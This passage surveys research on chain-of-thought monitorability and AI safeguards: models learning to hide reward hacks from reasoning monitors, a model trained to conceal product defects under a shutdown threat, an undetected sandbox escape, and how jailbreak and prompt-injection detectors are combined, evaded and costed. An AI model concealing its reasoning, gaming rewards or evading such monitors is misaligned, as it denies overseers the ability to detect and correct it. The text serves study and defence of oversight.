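Not every reward on reasoning leads to obfuscation. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards on reasoning that are aligned with the reward for the output, independent of it, or in conflict with it. According to the summary of their results in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), obfuscation can appear when the two rewards conflict.

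In a coding task, a reward for explaining the algorithm would probably be aligned with a reward for correct code, because the explanation helps the model write correct code. A reward for complete sentences would be roughly independent of the task reward. A penalty for planning to copy the tests' expected values would conflict with the task reward if the model could earn that reward by copying them.

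A penalty that is harmless in an environment without loopholes can therefore do harm in one that has them. This is a problem because developers are most likely to add the penalty when they suspect a loophole.

MacDermott and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite approach and rewarded reasoning that led a monitor to the right verdict. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues had better results with a similar reward in their first paper, but it required a correct label for every answer, and a developer who could label every hack could stop rewarding hacks in the first place.

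Avoiding rewards on reasoning isn't a complete solution either. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only the outputs can produce obfuscated reasoning, and that the obfuscation can carry over to tasks outside the training. A developer who inspects only the training tasks could miss its spread to other tasks.

### A flawed reward can be enough

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when the reward ignores the reasoning and is simply wrong about the output. They trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks:

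| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the flawed reward favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
| Judging | Preference scores for two answers that people liked equally | A score of 0.9 for the answer from Google's Gemini |
| Coding | A correct program | A program that passes some tests but not all |

Each combination also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with a correct reward, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a suspicious hint in the prompt, as it can in many other tests. By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and 59% to 67% on coding. The control models hacked on at most 15% of coding problems and never on the other tasks.

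On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, models could write three times the word limit after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". A token count could flag those runs, but it would not show what was wrong with the programs. A much stronger monitor did slightly better on length and coding, but not on judging, where the models rarely mentioned their bias.

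To combine missed hacks and false alarms into one figure, Yan and Hewitt use a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues:

score = adjusted true-positive rate × √(N₁ × N₀)

N₁ is the share of non-hacks from the model with the flawed reward that the monitor doesn't flag, and N₀ is the share of all answers from the control model that it doesn't flag. The adjustment allows for hacks that the model would have produced without the flawed reward. For the 20-billion-parameter model on coding, the hack rates were 67% with the flawed reward and 15% in the control, so the flawed reward accounts for (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or 78%, of the hacks. If the monitor flagged 39% of the hacks, its adjusted rate would be 0.39/0.78 = 0.5. If N₁ and N₀ were also both 0.9, its score would be 0.45. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The average score over all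 tasks and models was 0.13.

The word "degrades" in the paper's title slightly overstates this evidence. The control models hardly hacked, so the experiment can't show how well the monitor would have caught the same hacks before training. It does show that monitorability stayed low as hacking became common. These flawed rewards also openly contradict the prompt, which few real flawed rewards do. But when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two models and rose for the third, so the contradiction doesn't fully explain the low monitorability.

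To fix this, they first find out what the reward favours. They save outputs and rewards during an initial training run and ask a language model for eight descriptions of the reward. They keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. Then they restart training from the beginning, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The model learns from these attempts as if the description had not been there, so it learns to mention what the reward favours without being prompted.

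The monitor then caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%, and its average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The score rose less than the detection rate partly because false alarms increased, including on correctly trained models in the judging task. The hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so most models still misbehaved, though they did so more openly.

The description may be more useful than the repaired monitor. For the judging task, one description was that the reward favours the response written by Gemini, whatever its quality. A developer who read this could correct the reward before the second run and wouldn't need to teach the model to confess.

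### Shared information and useful information

Anwar and colleagues' first paper explains these failures with information theory. Call the prompt X, the reasoning Z and the output O. Let Y be what the monitor wants to know, such as whether the output is a hack. The mutual information between reasoning and output is the average reduction in uncertainty about the output when someone who knows the prompt also reads the reasoning:

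I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here H is entropy, now over entire outputs. If the mutual information is zero, the reasoning adds nothing to the prompt, and no monitor can gain from reading it. Some shared information is therefore necessary. It is not sufficient, because it may concern something irrelevant to the monitor:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is information about whether the output is a hack. The second is information about everything else in the output.

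Suppose that a model writes one of four equally likely programs. Each uses either a "for" loop or a "while" loop, and is either honest or a hack. The prompt alone leaves two bits of uncertainty about which program the model will write. Reasoning that mentions only the type of loop removes one bit, as does reasoning that mentions only whether the program is a hack, so the total shared information is the same. But in the first case a monitor still has to guess about the hack and is right half the time, while in the second it is always right.

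Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit. For an ideal monitor, reading the reasoning can't increase accuracy by more than

√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with information in nats. At 0.005 nats, for example, the gain is at most ten percentage points.

Accuracy can understate the benefit of reading the reasoning when hacks are rare. Suppose 10% of answers are hacks, and the reasoning behind one answer raises the estimated probability that it is a hack to 30%. The best single guess is still "no hack", so accuracy doesn't change. But an operator who wants to inspect the most suspicious answers can use the higher estimate to choose which ones to check.

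Even if the reasoning contains the right information, a real monitor can fall short of the ideal in two ways. With an information gap, the monitor misjudges what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning, for instance because the model uses a private code. With elicitation error, the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even if it knew the output, perhaps because it is too weak a model or because a persuasive excuse in the reasoning misleads it.

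A copy of the monitored model has no information gap because it responds to the reasoning in exactly the same way, but it can still make elicitation errors. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not very good at hiding messages in ordinary text.

A better monitor helps with both gaps, but it can't recover missing information. In the experiments with a monitor in the reward, the shared information fell along with the monitor's accuracy. Their rank correlation during training, where 1 means they always rise and fall together, was 0.93 on Python and 0.87 on maths. On the Lean task it was −0.1, so the amount of shared information doesn't always track what a monitor can find.

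### Rewarding the link between reasoning and output

If training can remove shared information, a developer can also reward it. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing several attempts at the same prompt:

reward = log p(output | prompt, own reasoning) − log [average of p(output | prompt, reasoning) over all attempts]

Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The experiments used 16 attempts and divided the result by the length of the output, so that long outputs would not get larger rewards.

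With this reward added to the task and monitor rewards, the Python model gradually stopped hacking and the maths model never started. The Lean model still hacked, but much less than before. This is probably because the monitor reward favours honest-looking reasoning and the new reward favours outputs that follow from the reasoning, so honest work satisfies both. The method doesn't need anyone to label the hacks.

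A model could try to cheat this reward too, by copying its answer into the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on science questions, and in some runs they told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimate of shared information rose by about a quarter. A language model used as a judge flagged deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of the texts. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, which looks somewhat optimistic given the copying.

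Scores for the quality of reasoning also need careful interpretation, because reasoning can evidently look more complete while becoming more misleading. Anwar and colleagues had a language model rate how completely the reasoning explained the answer, from 0 to 4. On Python, adding the monitor to the reward raised this rating from 0.8 to 1.7 but made the monitor less accurate. On maths, the rating rose from 2.1 to 3.3. Adding the information reward raised both ratings further.

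### Repairing a model afterwards

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same idea to repair models that have lost monitorability. The repair stage uses neither task rewards nor a monitor. It caps the reward for attempts whose reasoning is already informative, so that training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, the model could increase the shared information by giving ordinary sentences private meanings.

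These are the results for the Python model that had learned to hide its hacks:

| Training after the damage | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the focus on the least informative reasoning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Without the limit on changes to the output | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
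| Reward for longer reasoning instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed more than six in ten hacks after the full method. But undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less often rather than because the monitor caught a larger share.

Without the limit on changes to the output, the monitor caught more hacks but raised five times as many false alarms as with the full method. About two thirds of that model's answers were neither hacks nor correct programs, so training had damaged its ability to code. Rewarding longer reasoning produced texts about as long as the full method's, but the monitor caught hardly any more hacks, so length does not explain the repair.

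The repair stage doesn't reward the model for hacking or for satisfying a monitor, which may explain some of the drop in hacking. Hacking also fell when the model was rewarded for longer reasoning, though much less. It is still unknown whether the repair would last if the developer went back to training with the old rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves this question to future work, along with deliberate attempts at evasion.

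A second experiment began with a customer-support model that nobody had rewarded or penalised for its reasoning. Following a method from Haskins and colleagues (2026), the team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents. These first taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor noticed the concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model began to hide its strategy.

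When a product had a defect, this model denied it in 55.6% of answers, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of answers, and the monitor caught 93.1%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of these answers to less than 2%. The monitor's overall accuracy rose from 75.4% to 98.4%, so the higher detection rate did not come from flagging everything. However, in 43% of the scenarios with a defect, the model still denied it in at least one of four attempts.

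The third experiment rewarded shorter reasoning. Two hundred steps of this training lowered a model's rating for complete and readable reasoning on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, which neither stage of training had included, it recovered only 24%. This experiment is less convincing than the other two because it relies on the kind of rating that had risen on Python and maths while monitors were getting worse. A simple reward for longer reasoning was also competitive with the repair here.

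### Hiding on purpose

Training can cause a model to obfuscate its reasoning without any intent to hide it. In deliberate concealment, a model changes what it writes because it recognises that someone may read its reasoning. Removing the penalty from training should reduce unintended obfuscation but may do little about deliberate concealment. The customer-support model falls somewhere between the two because it learned about the monitor from its training documents.

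OpenAI tested how well models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, to find out whether they could conceal it. The models of the time struggled, but more recent ones do better. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a Google DeepMind finding that Gemini 4 Argon normally writes its reasoning out but can suppress information when told to. Such tests don't show how often a model would conceal its reasoning without being asked.

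### Where deployed models stand

After the accidental grading described earlier, OpenAI found no clear reduction in the affected models' monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Limited grading of this kind may therefore do little harm, but OpenAI still expects that enough of it would degrade monitorability.

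Other changes in how developers build models may matter more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write, as indirect measures of monitorability. Models with lower perplexity after initial training reasoned better without written steps, as did models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

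AISI's assessment also became more pessimistic during 2026. In May, its report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* found that existing methods largely worked well but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

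A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

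The first result gives reason to doubt that a model must write down a complicated plan before carrying it out. OpenAI's own tests do too. According to Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the monitor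 didn't read the models' reasoning, the test doesn't show how many of the other escapes a chain-of-thought monitor would have caught.

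## What makes a monitored signal harder to shape?

A signal is hard to shape when changing it also spoils the attack. Perplexity is easy to shape because an attacker can rewrite almost any request in ordinary prose without changing its meaning. A payment into a stranger's account is much harder to shape, since a thief who avoids making the payment gets nothing. Most signals lie between these two. Defenders can combine several signals, train detectors on evasive attacks or monitor something closer to the harm. They can also hide the signals or make each attempt require more resources. These measures mainly address outside attackers. Against pressure from training, developers can reward informative reasoning and keep some behavioural checks out of the reward.

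### Two detectors and one attacker

Suppose that two detectors each miss 30% of attacks, and the operator acts if either raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of attacks pass both. If the same change to an attack defeats both detectors, 30% pass and the second detector adds nothing. Between these two cases, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the misses:

share that passes both = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

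At a correlation of 0.5, for example, 19.5% of attacks pass.

The 9% chance of passing both detectors applies to an attack drawn at random, but an attacker can try several and reuse one that works. Ten unrelated attempts have a 61% chance of including at least one that passes both, and both detectors will then miss every copy of it. An attacker who knows about the detectors can also look for a single change that helps against both. For example, rewriting a garbled prompt in fluent prose lowers its perplexity under nearly any language model, over the whole text and in every window, so three perplexity filters would protect little better than one.

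Combining detectors also causes more false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless traffic flag up to 2% together. An operator who can accept only 1% has to make both detectors less strict, and each then misses more than 30% of harmful traffic. The total variation limit applies to the two signals jointly, so no way of combining their scores can avoid it.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) combined two small networks that detect reward hacking in the records of coding agents. One reads the agent's reasoning and commands, and the other reads the commands and their output without the reasoning. Of 167 hacks, the first network caught 143, the second caught 74, and the two together caught 150, which raised the detection rate from 85.6% to 89.8%. The second network also added 43 false alarms on 333 honest runs.

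The second network caught 7 of the 24 hacks that the first one missed. If the two networks' misses were independent, it would have caught about 11. The networks therefore overlap somewhat, but the gain was small mainly because the second network is weak. Belenky and colleagues go too far in concluding that the signal in the commands is almost entirely a subset of what the first network already captures.

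A more promising pair is a classifier that reads the text of a conversation and a probe that reads the model's internal activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this pair for Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 saved jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had similar training data. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's also let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

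The two detectors probably make different errors because they read different things. This suggests that a defender should choose a second detector whose errors differ from the first's, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate. But the people who wrote those jailbreaks were not trying to beat this pair, so the errors might overlap more under an attack designed for both.

### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger detector

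Running a text classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic uses the probe to screen everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

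In a cascade, a second detector checks only what the first one flags. This saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it doesn't catch more attacks than the second detector would alone, because both detectors must flag an attack. If each detector independently misses 30% of attacks, 51% get through, compared with 9% if an alarm from either detector is enough to stop an attack. The first detector must therefore miss very little. Its false alarms matter less, because they trigger the second detector instead of directly blocking a user.

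In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. People paid to find jailbreaks also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These are the results for the four systems they tested:

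| System | Computation, relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

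The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less clear. If the final system were exactly as weak as the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different models and were tested with different questions and rewards.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the third system that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

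Perplexity would be a poor decoding signal to use as the first stage. At a realistic threshold, the perplexity filter that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed most attacks, which would then never reach the second stage. Probes look much better suited. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performs about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

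OpenAI also uses several layers, and *Path to Astra* lists them as the model's own refusals, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and detection that runs after the event. OpenAI added classifiers that read activations for GPT-5.6, then worked on the refusals for GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about a fifth as many attacks for the other layers to catch. These may be the hardest to catch, though, because a prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model's refusals may also get past a classifier.

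### Training a detector on evasive attacks

A developer can also train the detector on evasive attacks. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tried this in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their detector targets instructions that attackers plant in the web pages and messages an agent reads. It scores each sentence and deletes the suspicious ones before the agent sees the text.

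Unlike most earlier detectors, it considers whether a sentence fits the user's request and the surrounding document. It uses an embedding φ, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each sentence, the detector computes φ for the sentence alone, and also the difference that the sentence makes to the whole:

φ(request + document) − φ(request + document without the sentence)

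An instruction to transfer money might fit a request to pay a bill but not a request to summarise hotel reviews. An attacker can reword the instruction, but it will still be out of place among the reviews.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark of fairly short agent tasks, and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. The fixed attack came with the benchmarks. For the adaptive attack, a program called AutoDojo repeatedly rewrote the planted text and tried it on the defended agent. The table compares the detector with PIGuard, which resisted adaptive attacks best in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and with Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. All results are for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

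| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, fixed attack | Tasks completed, adaptive attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, none | 65.8% | 43.3% | 42.1% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| AgentDojo, PIGuard | 44.5% | 31.7% | 35.6% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 62.0% | 47.4% | 46.1% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| AgentDojo, context-aware | 57.6% | 50.6% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
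| AgentDyn, none | 46.7% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| AgentDyn, PIGuard | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.5% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 6.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| AgentDyn, context-aware | 36.7% | 27.3% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

On the fixed AgentDojo attack, PIGuard and the context-aware detector both look perfect. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard lets through more than three times as many attacks as the context-aware detector. The context-aware detector lowers the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by eight to ten percentage points, much less than PIGuard does.

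However, the adaptive attack was not very strong. It did worse than the fixed attack against an undefended agent on both benchmarks, so a better search might raise the 8.0% and 8.6% considerably.

The detector in the table had not yet seen any evasive attacks. Liu and colleagues then added them to its training, with a weight α:

training loss = α × loss on evasive attacks + (1 − α) × loss on ordinary examples

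Some of the evasive examples came from a language model that paraphrased planted instructions. Others came from shifting the embeddings slightly in the direction that most increased the detector's error. The shifted embeddings may not correspond to any real text, but both methods gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness. On AgentDojo, training on these examples could reduce the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

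The benefit varied widely between kinds of task. Attack success fell sharply on banking and Slack tasks with little or no loss of usefulness, but on GitHub tasks it fell only modestly and usefulness suffered. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues built the training data from examples of banking, Slack and travel tasks. They recommend choosing α separately for each kind of task. The published trade-off curves show the settings that turned out best, but an operator would have to choose α before knowing which attacks will come.

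### Making evasion conflict with the attack

The rebuilt detector in *Revisiting JBShield* tries to make evasion work against the attack itself. It relies on the "refusal direction", a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each prompt, the detector measures alignment with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. Plain harmless prompts form one cluster in these numbers and plain harmful prompts form another. The score is the distance to the nearer cluster:

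M(x) = min( distance to harmless cluster, distance to harmful cluster )

The distance accounts for how much the 15 numbers normally vary, separately and together. A high score means a prompt resembles neither group, as happens when a suffix has partly suppressed the model's refusal. A plain harmful request gets a low score, so the detector doesn't flag it and the model is left to refuse it.

The study tested two attacks with full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, on 100 requests each. The better attack succeeded on 7%. It took about 514 search steps per request, 13 times as many as an attack on the detector's predecessor took. But most of those steps came from failed searches that ran to or near the 600-step limit. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as the attack on the predecessor.

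The measurements in *Revisiting JBShield* don't fit its explanation for the low success rate, which is that the attacker's two goals conflict because suppressing refusal moves a prompt away from the harmless cluster. Harmless prompts have positive values, refused harmful prompts have negative ones, and jailbreaks that succeeded against the older detector lie between them, so suppressing refusal seems to move a harmful prompt towards the harmless cluster.

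The attack's objective is also puzzling because, as printed, the part meant to help with evasion rewards prompts for moving away from the harmless cluster. In a pilot test of five weights for this part, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the part hindered the attack. The formula may contain a misprint. But if the search used it as printed, the attack partly undermined its own evasion, and the 7% result is weak evidence of what a sound attack would achieve.

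Attackers could also switch to fluent prompts. Without any adaptation, the detector missed 42% of prompts from PAIR and 28% of those from AutoDAN. *Revisiting JBShield* suggests adding a detector that analyses the prompt's meaning. All its tests used one model, Llama 3 8B.

Anthropic has better evidence that evading classifiers can make an attack less effective. Some attackers got past its older classifiers by scattering a harmful request through other text and disguising the reply. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to ordinary graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs correct technical instructions would get worse ones. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

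### Judging content and outcomes

A monitor that judges content can still depend on wording. The main network of Belenky and colleagues, which has 14 million parameters and ran on a laptop, turns the record of an agent's work into 128 numbers. A simple classifier uses them to estimate whether the agent hacked its task. The network's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, and its estimated cost was roughly a ten-thousandth of the judge's. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the network caught 83% of hacks and the judge caught 71%. The two were tested on different honest runs. On the same runs as the judge, the network's AUROC was 0.965.

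Belenky and colleagues then took 30 hacks that the network had caught and had Claude Haiku rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language. The commands stayed the same, so the agent still hacked every task, but the network missed seven of the 30 (23%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 41%. They didn't search for wording that would evade the network, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

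The 0.947 may also overstate the network's performance. A language model had rewritten the reasoning in all the hacks to remove open references to hacking, but apparently not in the honest runs, so the network could have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. The judge had no such training data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

Without the reasoning, the network's AUROC fell to 0.62. A version trained without reasoning reached 0.76 and caught 23% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Large judges that also lacked the reasoning did much better, with an AUROC of 0.92 and 44% of hacks caught, according to the benchmark's own figures. The commands evidently contain information that the small network can't use. But the version trained without reasoning mostly missed hacks that consisted of ordinary file browsing, which looks much like legitimate work.

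Checks on the action itself depend less on wording. In the table above, the attack success rate against Progent on AgentDojo was 7.9% for the fixed attack and 7.8% for the adaptive one, presumably because rewording an instruction doesn't change the resulting action. But on AgentDyn, Progent reduced the agent's task completion from 46.7% to 6.7% even when there was no attack. Rules about actions are easiest to write when the operator knows in advance what the agent will need to do.

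Some harms, such as giving a user dangerous information, involve no action to check, so a monitor has to judge the content of the answer. A weaker monitor may not understand what the main model writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the example of a user and a model communicating in a language or code that the monitor doesn't know. It also finds almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097), so operators can't expect more capable models to make up for weak monitors.

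### Hiding the signals

An operator can make an attacker's search less efficient by withholding token probabilities, monitor scores and the reasons for refusals. An attacker who sees a numerical score can tell whether a small change to a prompt helped, even if the prompt still fails. If the attacker sees only a refusal, they learn just that the prompt failed, and may not know whether the model or the monitor was responsible.

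But withholding scores doesn't stop attackers from searching. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the attacker knew neither the detector nor its threshold and could only try attacks on the defended agent, yet attack success against PIGuard on AgentDojo rose from zero to 26.7%. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON most of the time without knowing about its hidden check.

The operator can hide the alarm too, by letting a suspicious exchange finish and reviewing the account later. The attacker then can't immediately tell which message triggered the alarm. But if a single answer is dangerous, the review comes too late to prevent the harm. Delayed review makes more sense against people who need many successful requests, such as someone running a long cyberattack.

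Secrets can leak, and some protect little even before they do. An operator could change a perplexity threshold every day, but the prompts in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* scored low enough to pass almost any threshold that real users could tolerate. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers, who might find a weakness before an attacker does. Anthropic published the design of its cascade, including the weights of the two scores, but did not release the trained classifiers. Secrecy can add some protection to a defence that already holds up against attackers who know how it works, but a defence that doesn't hold up is safe only until attackers learn how it works.

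### Counting the cost of an attack

If every monitor can be broken, it is useful to measure how much work breaking one takes. The UK AI Security Institute timed its own experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks in two leading models released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

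The 40-fold figure compares two systems on biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects. Attacks on other subjects can be much easier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Openly released models are even easier to attack, because users can disable any monitor that comes with them and cheaply train them to stop refusing.

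Newer figures don't show a further jump. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute's researchers took six hours, close to the earlier seven, to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The subjects of the two tests also differ, and cyber requests are probably harder to police than requests about biological weapons because security professionals have legitimate reasons to make many of them.

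Expert hours are also an unstable unit, because automated tools can reduce the human effort an attack takes without any change to the defence. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can also automate the search. The *GPT-5.6* system card reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of data-centre chip time to look for universal jailbreaks.

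FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations that experts had guided. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. These are the results from July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
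| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Although these two models scored zero, a small share of the untested combinations might still work, as with any perfect score on 1,000 attempts. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a determined attacker would use. The test does show that some developers had closed weaknesses that others had left open. Newer versions don't always improve. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, where expert-guided attacks had found ten in Grok 4.3, but in the other four fields it had about as many as before or more.

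The cheapest suitable model limits how much protection the others provide. Someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58 has no reason to spend seven hours on a better-defended system. Making attacks slow or expensive matters most for the strongest models, because attackers can't yet get the same help elsewhere. The institute argues that good defences on those models can give people time to prepare before the same abilities become widely available.

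How long a jailbreak lasts matters as much as how long it takes to find. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and works for 30 days, the attacker does about 14 minutes of work per day of access. If the operator blocks it within a day, the attacker has done seven hours of work for at most one day of access. A monitor that misses the first attack can still increase the work needed per day of access if it keeps records that help the operator recognise the attack afterwards.

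All these figures describe whole systems, so they don't measure what any one signal contributes. To measure that, a tester has to repeat the attack with the signal switched off, as Boreiko and colleagues did for perplexity filters.
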